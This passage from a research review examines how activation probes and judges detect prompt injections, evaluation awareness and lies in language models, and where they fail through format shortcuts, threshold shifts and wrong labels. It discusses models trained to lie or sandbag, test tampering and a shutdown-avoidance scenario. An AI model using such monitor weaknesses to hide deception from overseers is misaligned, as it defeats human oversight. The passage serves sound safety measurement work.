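| Standard data | 0.94 | 57% | 96% | 85% |
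| With clean moments from other positions | 0.97 | 45% | 94% | 80% |
| With clean twins | 0.99 | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| With look-alikes | 0.94 | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| With plain-text attacks | 0.94 | 64% | 96% | 87% |
| With clean twins and look-alikes | 0.98 | 16% | 9% | 26% |

Clean twins remove most of the position shortcut, and look-alikes remove most of the formatting shortcut. Using the same number of clean moments from other positions helps much less than using twins, so the benefit comes from the match, not just from having more harmless data.

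AUROC shows that the additions change alarms on twins in different ways. Adding twins reduces alarms by making the probe better at telling an attack from its twin, which raises AUROC from 0.94 to 0.99. Adding look-alikes cuts alarms on twins by 20 points but leaves AUROC at 0.94, because scores for both attacks and twins drop relative to the threshold. Adding plain-text attacks has the opposite effect, raising alarms on twins to 64% at the same AUROC.

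The gain in detection is less certain than the drop in false alarms. At a threshold that flags 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, the probe trained on matched negatives catches a median 95% of the attacks that the agent obeyed. The standard probe catches 79%, but the new classifier already catches 91% on the standard data. These figures are based on only 48 to 163 successful attacks per model. The 95% interval for the improvement over the standard probe excludes zero for three of the six models, while the interval for the improvement over the new classifier on standard data excludes zero for one. Each false alarm at this stage triggers a slower second check, so a large reduction in false alarms can be worthwhile even if detection stays the same.

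### New applications, other templates and a text-only filter

Kale and Vishwanath also trained on two applications and tested on the other two. In this test, matched negatives reduced the median share of twins flagged from 70% to 6%, but AUROC for separating real attacks from twins rose only from 0.90 to 0.92. The share of plain-text attacks flagged fell from 95% to 58%.

At the median rates for plain-text attacks and twins, d' rises from 1.12 to 1.76 and c moves from −1.08 to +0.68. Most of the change in new applications is therefore a stricter criterion. When the threshold is set to flag 5% of twins, matched negatives raise the share of attacks caught from 30% to 82% for Gemma-4-31B but lower it slightly for both Nemotron models.

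Many of the attacks that the probe missed did no harm because the agent ignored them. Qwen3.5-9B obeyed 8% of the attacks that the probe missed and 49% of those that the probe caught. This pattern held for four of the six models. The other two, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma-4-31B, obeyed missed and caught attacks about equally often.

The formatting repair only partly carries over to other templates. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices behind a "TODO:" label or a fake system-message header, the repaired probe flagged 49% of them in seen applications, compared with 11% of look-alikes in the template it had trained on. The new classifier with standard data did worse, flagging 92%. Training on look-alikes in every template might close the gap, but they did not test this. All these results come from AgentDojo, which reuses the same attacker accounts within an application, so in seen applications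 a probe may have learned to recognise an account number.

A simpler detector did as well as the probe on some tests. Kale and Vishwanath trained a text-only filter that counts words and word pairs in the latest tool output, gives rare ones more weight, and feeds the result into a logistic regression. With matched negatives, it reached an AUROC of 0.99 against twins in seen applications and flagged 4% of look-alikes. But it caught 85% of plain-text attacks, compared with 96% for the probe.

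In new applications, the filter's AUROC for real attacks was still 0.99, higher than the probe's 0.92. But with the threshold from the training applications, the filter stopped only 38% of successful attacks, while the probe stopped 82%. With a threshold set on the new application's own traffic, the filter stopped 87% and the probe 74%. The filter still ranked attacks well, but its scores had shifted too far for the old threshold to work. Reading activations therefore has a practical advantage here because the threshold remains usable, but the results do not show that it discriminates better.

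### Controls for banners and successful attacks

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, had already tested a no-model baseline on an agent that works from screenshots. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 80 recorded web tasks, 20 of them for testing. They placed injections in a banner on the screenshot, in the text description of the page's elements, or in a tool's output. The probe's AUROC was 0.998 for banners, 0.705 for text descriptions and 0.771 for tool output.

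Their baseline used four numbers: the step, the length of the task, the length of the prompt, and the difference in length between the prompt and its clean version. Its AUROC was inevitably 1.000 on both kinds of text injection, because the difference in length is zero for every clean prompt and positive for every injected one. A monitor in use couldn't calculate that difference, because it has no clean version to compare with, but it could calculate all seven of Kale and Vishwanath's statistics. The baseline's perfect score also doesn't show that the probe relied on length, since the probe scored much lower. In a more informative comparison, with harmless text of roughly the same length, the probe's AUROC was 0.355 for page text and 0.362 for tool output, so it usually ranked the harmless text above the attack.

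For the banners, Li and colleagues changed only the content and kept the position, size, font and colour the same. The probe ranked the malicious banner above a coloured rectangle without text in 99% of random pairs, above harmless commands in 72%, and above gibberish in 49% (95% interval 33% to 65%). The probe evidently responds to text in a banner, but there is little sign that the text has to be malicious. The evidence is inconclusive because the test had only 20 banners of each kind, the harmless commands came from a pool of five, and the gibberish kept the punctuation and capitalisation of the attacks.

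Larger sets of matched cases now exist for web pages. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) contains 38,675 pairs of attack and control pages, built mainly from injections on real websites. Even strong detectors flagged many of the harmless control pages.

The choice of attacks also affects how well a probe scores. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared 2,000 attacks per model with 1,000 harmless prompts in the same template. An adapted version of the probe from Dong, Liu and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.836 on a Qwen model and 0.683 on a Gemma model. On Gemma, it reached 0.855 for attacks that the model obeyed but only 0.615 for those it did not. PIShield, a probe trained to separate clean from injected prompts, showed the reverse pattern, with 0.821 for successful attacks and 0.980 for unsuccessful ones. Evaluations could therefore rank the two probes differently depending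 on whether they count every injection or only successful attacks, even with identical harmless cases.

### Leaving whole datasets out

Evaluators often combine several public datasets, which gives a probe another shortcut: recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combines 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts, including injections, requests for harmful information and attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so identifying any of these eleven is enough to determine the label. A classifier trained to identify the dataset from the final layer's activations was right 89% of the time.

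Ordinary cross-validation splits the pooled prompts at random, so each dataset contributes to both training and testing. Fomin compared it with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which tests each dataset with a probe trained on all the others. AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.996 to 0.912, equivalent to a drop in d' from 3.75 to 1.91 if the two classes' scores have equal spread. On three other models it fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920. Seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, failed to close the gap.

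Part of this drop may come from shifts in the criterion. The AUROC of 0.912 pools scores from separately trained probes, so if one dataset's scores all run high, its harmless prompts can outrank malicious prompts from another. The best threshold varied from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. But the probes also ranked prompts poorly within some datasets, with an AUROC of 0.655 on BIPIA, a collection of injections in emails, code and tables.

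Liu found a similar problem with PIGuard, a text detector whose training data included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless cases on each benchmark, PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections in BIPIA (d' = 3.98) and 2.1% in AgentDojo (d' = 0.29).

Even when a dataset is left out of training, the attacks and harmless cases used for testing can still differ in more than whether they contain an injection. All of Fomin's agentic attacks, in which the malicious instruction arrives through a tool, come from InjecAgent, a dataset with no harmless cases. The false-alarm rates are measured on ordinary prompts and emails. A probe that gave high scores to any conversation with a tool call would therefore do as well on these tests as one that detected malicious instructions, and only a test on harmless tool outputs could distinguish the two.

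The same results also provide a test of the equal-spread assumption, because Fomin reports the hit rate for these attacks at three false-alarm rates.

| F | H | z(F) | z(H) | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 24.3% | −2.652 | −0.697 | 1.96 |
| 3.0% | 87.9% | −1.881 | 1.170 | 3.05 |
| 4.4% | 94.5% | −1.706 | 1.598 | 3.30 |

d' rises by more than half between the strictest threshold and the most lenient, whereas it would be the same in each row if the harmless and attack scores were equally spread out. The slope of the z-ROC is about 2.4 between each pair of neighboring points. This fits two normal distributions in which the harmless scores are 2.4 times as spread out as the attack scores, and d_a is then about 3.1 at all three thresholds.

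The harmless prompts come from varied sources, while the agentic attacks all share one format. This probably explains why d' changes so much with the threshold for those attacks. At a threshold of 0.5, Fomin's probes flagged 0.4% of the prompts in one set of instructions but 17.4% of the emails from the company Enron. For the more varied injections in emails, code and tables, d' changes much less, from 1.83 at the strictest threshold to 2.14 and 2.09 at the others.

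Suppose an operator assumed that the probe's scores had equal spread on attacks and harmless cases. From the d' of 3.05 at 3% false alarms, they would expect to catch 65% of agentic attacks after tightening the threshold to 0.4% false alarms, but the probe caught only 24%.

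## Separating test context from test format: probes for evaluation awareness

Kale and Vishwanath made a clean version of an attack by leaving out the injection and keeping everything else. A test has no equivalent part to remove, because a prompt is a test only by virtue of who sent it and why. A maths question from a benchmark reads the same when a student pastes it into a chat. Probes for evaluation awareness therefore rely on cues that usually accompany tests. The most obvious cue is format, because benchmarks often use fixed templates and lettered answer options, while users mostly write free text.

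### The first probes and the claim about model size

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built probes that several later studies copied. Their main training set consists of questions about whether the model knows it is being evaluated, each paired with the answers "yes" and "no". They set the probe's weights to the average difference between Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's activations at the two answers. They built a probe for each combination of six training sets and 80 layers, 480 in total, and chose among them by AUROC on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), half from tests and half from deployment.

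The probe that Nguyen and colleagues chose had an AUROC of 0.816, which corresponds to a d' of 1.27 if the scores are normal with equal spread. Random directions reached 0.517, prompt length alone 0.584, and the number of special characters 0.598. They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation. These controls make it unlikely that length and punctuation explain the whole result, but none of them tests for layout. The prompts that the probe classed as tests often had more structure or formatting, and its false alarms included maths questions from real users that looked like benchmark items.

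*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported that evaluation awareness grows with size as a power law. It measured awareness as the distance of AUROC from 0.5 at each model's best layer, so an AUROC of 0.20 counts as much as one of 0.80. But a probe with an AUROC of 0.20 ranks deployment prompts above tests in 80% of random pairs. Its d' is −1.19, and a monitor that used it would flag ordinary traffic more readily than tests. Reversing its scores would fix this only if d' stays negative on other data.

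Taking the best layer also favours large models, because they have more layers and so more chances of a large deviation from 0.5. Llama-70B has 80 layers, while a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model has about 25. The size of this advantage is unclear, since neighbouring layers usually give similar scores. Formatting also affected the measure on GPT-OSS-20B, where the developer's standard chat template gave a much higher peak than two alternative templates.

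Chaudhary and colleagues excluded Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, from the main analysis because they suspected benchmark contamination. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5, and found no sign that they had memorised the SAD prompts. The peak AUROC for Qwen rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, then fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and was 0.730 at 32 billion. For Gemma 2, it fell steadily from 0.756 to 0.586 as model size increased. The highest value, 0.873, came from a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, also found their highest probe AUROC on SAD, 0.860, in a 1-billion-parameter Llama. These results are hard to reconcile with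 a general power law.

The sign is also a problem in Manek's results. Manek's weights point from deployment towards evaluation, but the AUROC calculation counts deployment prompts as the positive class. Taken literally, an AUROC of 0.873 means that the deployment prompt gets the more test-like score in 87% of random pairs. Manek warns against this reading because the weights come from the answer token while the scores average over the whole prompt, and says the AUROC measures separability only "up to polarity". That may be enough to show that the activations differ in some way between the two sets of prompts, but a monitor also has to identify which set is the test.

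### Crossing format with context

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two explanations by varying format and context independently.

| | Benchmark format | Casual format |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | First lines of dialogues from the benchmark MuTual |
| Deployment | User prompts from ShareGPT, rewritten as benchmark questions | User prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of shared chats |

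Devbunova trained the standard probe to distinguish benchmark-format tests from casual deployment prompts, the contrast used in earlier studies. She matched the two sets for length, with 1,076 prompts in each, and trained logistic regressions on the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the results for layer 24, and results for the other layers were nearly the same. d' and c are calculated from the reported rates, with the log-linear correction where a rate is zero.

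| Comparison | Tests flagged | Deployment prompts flagged | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark-format tests and casual deployment prompts | 98.8% | 0% | 5.6 | +0.5 |
| Both in benchmark format | 98.8% | 94.5% | 0.66 | −1.93 |
| Both in casual format | 0% | 0% | not measurable | above +3 |

The probe separates the prompts in the first row almost perfectly, but mostly because of their format. It flags a user's request laid out like a benchmark question nearly as often as a real benchmark question. Subtracting the second d' from the first leaves 4.9, so format accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the apparent sensitivity. The probe flagged no casual deployment prompts, so the exact share depends on the correction applied to that zero rate.

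The probe scores nearly all prompts in benchmark format far above the threshold and nearly all in casual format far below it, whether they are tests or deployment prompts. Format therefore sets the criterion, which differs by about 5 units of spread between the last two rows. The last row does not rule out sensitivity to casual tests, because the probe might still score them higher than casual deployment prompts. Only an AUROC from the raw scores could show whether it does.

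Even the d' of 0.66 may be too high. The probe's training data included the benchmark-format tests but not the rewritten prompts. In addition, a language model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the benchmark versions of the user prompts, so their wording may differ from real benchmark questions.

Some of the first rewrites contained answers that DeepSeek-V3 had filled in. Before Devbunova removed this flaw, the probe flagged only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites. With those false-alarm rates, d' would have been between 1.7 and 2.1, about three times the final value. Something in the filled-in answers evidently let the probe distinguish them from ordinary benchmark questions. Another set of rewrites put the user prompts into academic language but kept the free format. The probe flagged almost none of these, so it responds to layout rather than formal tone.

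### Did paired training teach the probe about context?

Devbunova then trained a second probe on all four kinds of prompt, so that format no longer predicted the label. On held-out prompts in benchmark format, it flagged 98.5% of tests and 7.2% of deployment prompts, giving a d' of 3.63 and a c of −0.35. In casual format, it flagged every test and no deployment prompts. Devbunova concluded that the probe had learned the underlying concept.

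A simpler explanation is that the probe may recognise which dataset a prompt came from. Every deployment prompt came from ShareGPT, every casual test from MuTual, and the other tests from three benchmarks, so a probe that recognised these sources would do as well as one that recognised tests. As with Fomin's pooled datasets, a random split between training and test data can't distinguish the two kinds of probe.

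MuTual's opening lines are also doubtful examples of tests. Devbunova removed the rest of each dialogue, leaving a single line of conversation in place of a benchmark item, and calls the result an approximation. These lines are shorter than the other prompts, so the probe could also use length as a cue.

Safety benchmarks provide a partial check because neither probe was trained on them. AdvBench and HarmBench consist of harmful requests that test whether a model refuses. The paired probe flagged none of the 920 prompts from these two benchmarks, so it doesn't detect tests in general, although Llama-3.1-8B may not represent such requests as tests. A more direct check would leave MuTual out of training and test the probe on conversational tests from another benchmark and chats from a collection other than ShareGPT.

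Heidari and colleagues tested their probe on new sources, but with the same kind of confound, because all their test prompts came from MASK and all their deployment prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The best layer of each of their six models reached an AUROC above 0.7, while several layers fell below 0.5. They also compared MASK prompts with one another, which holds the source constant. There, the probe's score had a rank correlation of less than 0.19 with how clearly the model's output expressed awareness of being tested, and for most models a random direction performed as well. However, the models rarely expressed such awareness, so there was little variation for the probe to predict.

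Nayan and colleagues reused Devbunova's four kinds of prompt to test the models' own answers. The best of 32 runs had an AUROC of 0.622, and one model scored as low as 0.329. Gemma2-9B-Instruct scored 0.676 on ordinary transcripts but only 0.508 on these prompts, because it called nearly everything in benchmark format a test. Its answers thus follow the same pattern as the standard probe's alarms. Probes on ten Gemma models did somewhat better, with AUROCs of 0.631 to 0.752 at the best layer. But the best layer was chosen using the same prompts, and the average over all layers and models was about 0.51.

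Nayan and colleagues nevertheless argue that models represent evaluation independently of format. They trained a logistic regression on Gemma2-9B-Instruct's activations for SAD prompts, and its AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above after they altered the prompts, while the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%. But each alteration added the same text to every prompt, such as a request for output in JSON or a statement that the assistant is undergoing testing. Any differences in layout and subject matter between the two classes remained, so a probe that relied on them would also keep a high AUROC. A probe made from average differences, as in Nguyen and colleagues' method, stayed near chance on the same prompts.

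The more robust result is that common measures of evaluation awareness are inconsistent with one another. Nayan and colleagues compared six of them across 37 models, and only one of the 15 pairwise correlations was significant. Models whose answers best identified tests changed their behaviour least when a harmful request was framed differently. The rank correlation between a model's best probe AUROC and how well its answers identified tests was only −0.11. A high probe score on one dataset is therefore weak evidence of evaluation awareness by any other measure.

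### A label for each prompt

Labels would be a problem even for a probe that passed every format control, because the source of a prompt shows whether it is a test but not whether the model treated it as one. A model may mistake a benchmark question for an ordinary request, and people who chat with a model sometimes try to test it.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing label by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer when it recognises an evaluation, while rarely mentioning evaluation in its written reasoning. The model used the sign on 99.7% of MMLU questions, 14.8% of WildChat prompts and 5.0% of HarmBench requests. When the system prompt stated that the model was not under evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset tested.

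They then tried to predict the sign from activations that the model computes before writing it. The ten probes were trained on the original Qwen model's activations, so they contained no information about the sign's meaning. The table shows AUROCs at the last position before the model starts to reason. The best probe was trained on reasoning in which the original model mentioned being tested. The other probe in the table was trained on the same 16 pairs of short prompts that Heidari and colleagues used.

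| Dataset | Best probe | 16-pair probe |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.477 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.850 | 0.931 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.494 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.443 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.485 |

Each row compares prompts from a single dataset, which removes differences between datasets, but format can still vary within a dataset. The prompts from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. The high values in that row are therefore weak evidence of evaluation awareness.

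A median AUROC of 0.661 corresponds to a d' of 0.59. Assuming equal spread, a probe with that d' would catch about 4% of the tests that the model recognises if its false-alarm rate were set at 1%. All four probes built from contrasting prompts scored below 0.5 on WildChat, though the 95% interval for the 16-pair probe includes 0.5. Scores of 0.443 and 0.557 on that probe's results would be equally good under a measure based on distance from 0.5. Two methods that read activations in more elaborate ways reached medians of at most 0.717 and 0.632.

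These results may underestimate the probes. Fine-tuning changed the model after the probes' weights were fixed, and the sign is an imperfect label because it follows cues such as a multiple-choice layout much more closely than suspicions about the purpose of a request, which the original model mentioned mainly on safety tests. Donnelly and colleagues have also built only one such model. Adding the 16-pair direction to the activations raised the share of HarmBench answers with the sign from 5% to 41%, so a direction can influence the behaviour without ranking individual prompts well.

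### Hit rates without false-alarm rates

Nguyen and colleagues used their probe to check whether existing deception tests look realistic to a model. It classified 37% of the prompts in one dataset as tests, 81% in a role-playing dataset, 94% in one on deliberate underperformance and 100% in one on insider trading. They suggested that models may easily identify current deception tests as artificial.

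Since every prompt in these datasets is a test, each percentage is only a hit rate. The hit rate of 94% would give a d' of only 0.29 if the probe also flagged 90% of real transcripts of the same kind, but 3.2 if the false-alarm rate were 5%.

The study used a set of short instructions, Alpaca, as a control, and most of the deception datasets scored clearly apart from it. But short instructions differ from a long scenario about insider trading in many ways besides whether they are tests. The threshold doesn't rule out false positives either. Nguyen and colleagues chose it to maximise H − F on SAD, which puts it midway between the two averages if the scores are normally distributed with equal spread. At an AUROC of 0.816, the probe would then flag about 26% of SAD's deployment prompts, and that rate could be very different on another kind of transcript.

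Their results show signs of such a shift. Some datasets had deceptive and honest versions of the same conversations. Both versions were equally artificial, but the deceptive ones tended to get more test-like scores. Deception in the text may therefore raise the score whether or not the conversation is a test.

To measure the false-alarm rate, an evaluator needs deployment transcripts as matched negatives. For the insider-trading scenario, these would be records of agents doing real financial work, with similar system prompts, tools and lengths, including some high-stakes or suspicious cases. They should also include automated traffic. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models judge whether transcripts come from tests, dropped a question from an earlier study because the question assumed that every deployment user is human and so mislabelled systems such as an email-classification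 pipeline. The judge answers several yes-or-no questions about each transcript, and the share of "test" answers is used as a graded score, so the benchmark can report AUROC as well as accuracy at one threshold.

Asking a model directly whether it was being evaluated requires the same comparison. Donnelly and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute finding that Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations in 45.5% of cases when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. A shift of 1.04 units in the criterion could account for the whole increase. Comparing how often each model mistakes real deployment transcripts for tests would show whether Opus 4.6 is better at telling the two apart or just more inclined to call any transcript a test.

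### Comparing transcripts in pairs

A forced choice largely removes the effect of the judge's criterion. The judge sees one test transcript and one deployment transcript and has to say which is the test. If the judge is suspicious of everything, both transcripts seem more test-like by the same amount, so the choice stays the same. If the judge has no preference for either position, the share of correct choices equals AUROC and converts to d' in the same way. A preference for the transcript shown first can still affect the result, so each pair should appear in both orders.

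In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) used this design to evaluate Petri, an automated auditor that tests a model by simulating users and working environments. Their realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge mistakes the audit for the real transcript. A rate of 50% would mean the judge cannot tell them apart. They ran 50 audits of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would tamper with impossible software tests, and compared each audit with 25 real coding sessions.

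The win rate was 4.6% with Petri's usual invented materials and 32.8% when the auditor could use real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The judge, also Sonnet 4.5, was therefore right in 95.4% of pairs in the first case and 67.2% in the second, so d' fell from about 2.4 to 0.6. This conversion is approximate because the percentages are averages over audits of varying realism. Sonnet 4.5's rate of tampering did not change significantly.

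Kissane and colleagues also had the judge rate transcripts one at a time, from 0 for certainly a test to 10 for certainly real. The judge sometimes confidently rated real coding sessions as tests. The pairwise comparison prevents a general tendency to rate transcripts as tests from making an audit look less realistic than it is.

Particular content can still make a transcript seem unrealistic. When Kissane and colleagues paired real transcripts with each other, the judge consistently rated harmful WildChat conversations less realistic than ordinary coding sessions. A high-stakes audit can therefore lose a realism comparison with a routine session because of its subject, however realistic its environment. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near 0% even with the real materials. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the materials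 again raised it to 19.3%.

The choice of deployment transcripts therefore matters as much for a forced choice as for a false-alarm rate. The 25 coding sessions all came from one researcher's work, and the mixed set had only 30 transcripts: 10 coding sessions, 10 harmful requests and 10 conversations with users in unusual or vulnerable situations. The win rate also depends on the judge, and a judge choosing which of two finished transcripts is a test has an easier task than a model trying to recognize a test in the middle of a conversation.

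A probe's AUROC already serves as its forced-choice result. With Devbunova's four kinds of prompt, the evaluator can restrict it to pairs with the same format. But a monitor scores one transcript at a time and compares that score with a threshold, so the evaluator still needs to measure its false-alarm rate on the traffic it will screen.

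## Checking labels and thresholds: probes for deception

Whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the model believes, so lies are harder to label than test prompts, which can be identified by their source. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested four lie detectors on 31 open models that they prompted to lie and 13 models that they trained to lie. Three of the detectors did much worse on the models trained to lie. Interpreting that drop requires knowing whether the labels are right, how well the scores separate lies from honest answers, and where the thresholds are set.

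### Does the model believe the opposite?

For the prompted lies, Cooney and colleagues built a test called Varied Deception. It pairs trivia questions with system prompts that either ask for honesty or give the model a reason to lie, such as pressure or a role to play. Like Tyagi and Heimersheim, they kept only the questions the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Role-play still leaves some doubt about whether a false answer is a lie, because the model may take on its character's beliefs.

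Lies that come from training are harder to label. Suppose developers fine-tune a model to deny that it knows the user's gender. The model may believe something about the user's gender and hide it, or it may only have learned to produce a denial whenever the question comes up. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open "model organisms", as researchers call such deliberately altered models, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. One family underperforms on tests unless the prompt contains a password. Its developers wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", which means underperforming on purpose.

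Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models to lie, starting from two Qwen models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The 13 models cover seven hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations on AI safety or giving wrong answers to maths questions asked in English. Each model discusses its behaviour in its reasoning and denies it in its answer. The researchers excluded from the test any lie for which the reasoning didn't clearly show what the model believed.

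The training data included such reasoning, so the models might have learned to recite it. To check, Cooney and colleagues asked questions whose answers depend on the belief, without mentioning it. In one, they asked the model to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery on the corner" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. A model that believes the user is a woman should write "allée". The models based on Qwen 3.6 acted on the trained gender in 78% of such cases, and those based on Qwen 3.5 in 60%. An earlier open model, trained to believe that the user is female, still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

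Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this method is circular. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so the test contains only lies that some method can already find. Here the lies are found by reading the model's reasoning, so the test favours any detector that also reads it.

### What wrong labels do to d' and c

Cooney and colleagues also checked the labels in one part of Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues. In this part, a model counts as lying if it answers a multiple-choice question about hazardous knowledge correctly under harmless wordings and incorrectly under a harmful one. If the answer key is wrong, this pattern doesn't show that the model lied. A checking model's output conflicted with the key for 34% of the cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. The checking model also makes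 mistakes, but spot checks by hand suggested that about a third of the underlying question set may be mislabelled.

Errors on this scale distort both measures. The table shows what an evaluator would measure with two kinds of wrong label, using a probe that flags 95% of real lies and 5% of honest answers.

| Labels | Measured hit rate | Measured false-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 95% | 5% | 3.29 | 0.00 |
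| One in three "lies" is honest | 65% | 5% | 2.03 | +0.63 |
| One in ten "honest" answers is a lie | 95% | 14% | 2.73 | −0.28 |

In the second row, some honest answers are labelled as lies. The probe correctly doesn't flag most of them, but the evaluator counts these as misses, which makes the probe seem less sensitive and too strict. Lowering the threshold would only add false alarms. In the third row, the probe seems too ready to raise alarms because it catches lies labelled as honest. Mislabelling honest answers as lies also lowers AUROC, because the probe can do no better than chance when it ranks two honest answers. If one in three supposed lies is actually honest, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 0.83.

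These figures assume that the mislabelled cases look like any other honest answer. If the mislabelled cases share a recognisable feature, such as a role-play prompt, a detector trained on the same kind of label can learn that feature, and its measured sensitivity will be too high instead of too low.

Labels were also unstable in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study by Anthropic research fellows Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026). They first labelled answers automatically, by checking whether a model contradicted what it had said under a neutral prompt. A GPT-5 judge with access to the full record then changed about 25% of the labels overall, and 46% for self-sycophancy, where a model judges a message differently if it appears to be its own. Chance was one cause, because a user's opinion sometimes changes a model's answer at random, in either direction, and the automatic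 method counted every change towards the user's view as a lie.

Hopkins and colleagues also draw on an argument by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) that some deceptive behaviour is a reflex. A stick insect, for example, gives observers a false belief without planning to. A model may likewise agree with its user by reflex, without holding a contrary belief at that moment, in which case there is no contrary belief for a probe to detect.

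### A threshold set on tokens instead of responses

One of the four detectors, which Cooney and colleagues call the Apollo probe, is a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. Its training data pairs statements of fact with a system prompt that asks for either honesty or deception. The probe learns to distinguish the two kinds of prompt using the activations on all but the last few words of the statement. To score a response, it averages over the response's tokens.

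The published hit rate was at least 96% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying the released code where it differed from the published description. According to that description, each response's score is the average of its token scores, and the threshold is the score that 1% of harmless responses exceed. The code instead set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the harmless responses. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the hit rate on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

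The correction changes only the threshold, so the ranking of the responses and the AUROC stay the same. The mistake was to pair a hit rate from one threshold with a false-alarm rate from another, which also distorts any d' calculated from the pair. The table shows the size of this distortion, assuming the scores in both classes have equal spread. The false-alarm rate in the second row is estimated from the d' in the third.

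| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 96% | 1% (intended) | 4.08 | +0.29 |
| Released threshold | 96% | about 12% | 2.95 | −0.28 |
| Corrected threshold | 73.2% | 1% | 2.95 | +0.85 |

The published pair therefore overstates d' by more than a unit, although the probe's sensitivity did not change. Even 2.95 may be too high as a measure of lie detection. This is because the harmless responses come from Alpaca, the set of short instructions that Nguyen and colleagues used as a control, and differ from role-play in much more than honesty.

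The released threshold was too low, which is surprising because single tokens usually vary more than averages do, so a percentile of token scores should be higher than the same percentile of response averages. Differences in response length could explain this. Suppose 97 harmless responses have 200 tokens each, all scoring below 1, and three have ten tokens each, with average scores of 3, 4 and 5. The short responses supply only 0.15% of the tokens, so the 99th percentile of all token scores is below 1, and a threshold there flags all three short responses. To flag just one response in 100, the threshold would have to be above 4.

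The same question about units arises with *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use tools under pressure. Its probe for falsified results had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of deceptive runs at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%. If deceptive and neutral scores were equally spread, we would expect 79% and 71% from that AUROC. The comparison also favors the probe if one alarm is enough to flag a run, because a run contains many turns. At 2% per turn, an honest run of 20 turns would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm if the turns were independent.

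### Two losses on the trained liars

Cooney and colleagues also tested three other detectors. Their own Did-You-Lie probe adds the question "did you lie in the last message?" and reads the activations at the model's yes or no. The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the model's answer and uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of activations. The third detector is a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the model's reasoning and answer and rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10. A rating of 8 or more counts as an alarm. For the three detectors other than the judge, Cooney and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1% of Alpaca responses.

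On prompted lies, all four tended to have higher balanced accuracy on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 against a general capability index. Since balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, this could mean that lies are easier to detect in stronger models, or that the Alpaca threshold suits those models better. Comparing AUROC across the 31 models would help separate these two explanations.

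Cooney and colleagues report both measures for the trained liars. The table gives their medians for prompted lies on the same base models and then for the trained liars, along with the d' that corresponds to each AUROC and the highest balanced accuracy possible at that d'. Balanced accuracy reaches its maximum, Φ(d'/2), when the threshold is midway between the two averages.

| Detector | AUROC | d' | Best possible balanced accuracy | Reported balanced accuracy |
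|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.91 → 0.75 | 1.90 → 0.95 | 0.83 → 0.68 | 0.85 → 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.87 → 0.75 | 1.59 → 0.95 | 0.79 → 0.68 | 0.81 → 0.65 |
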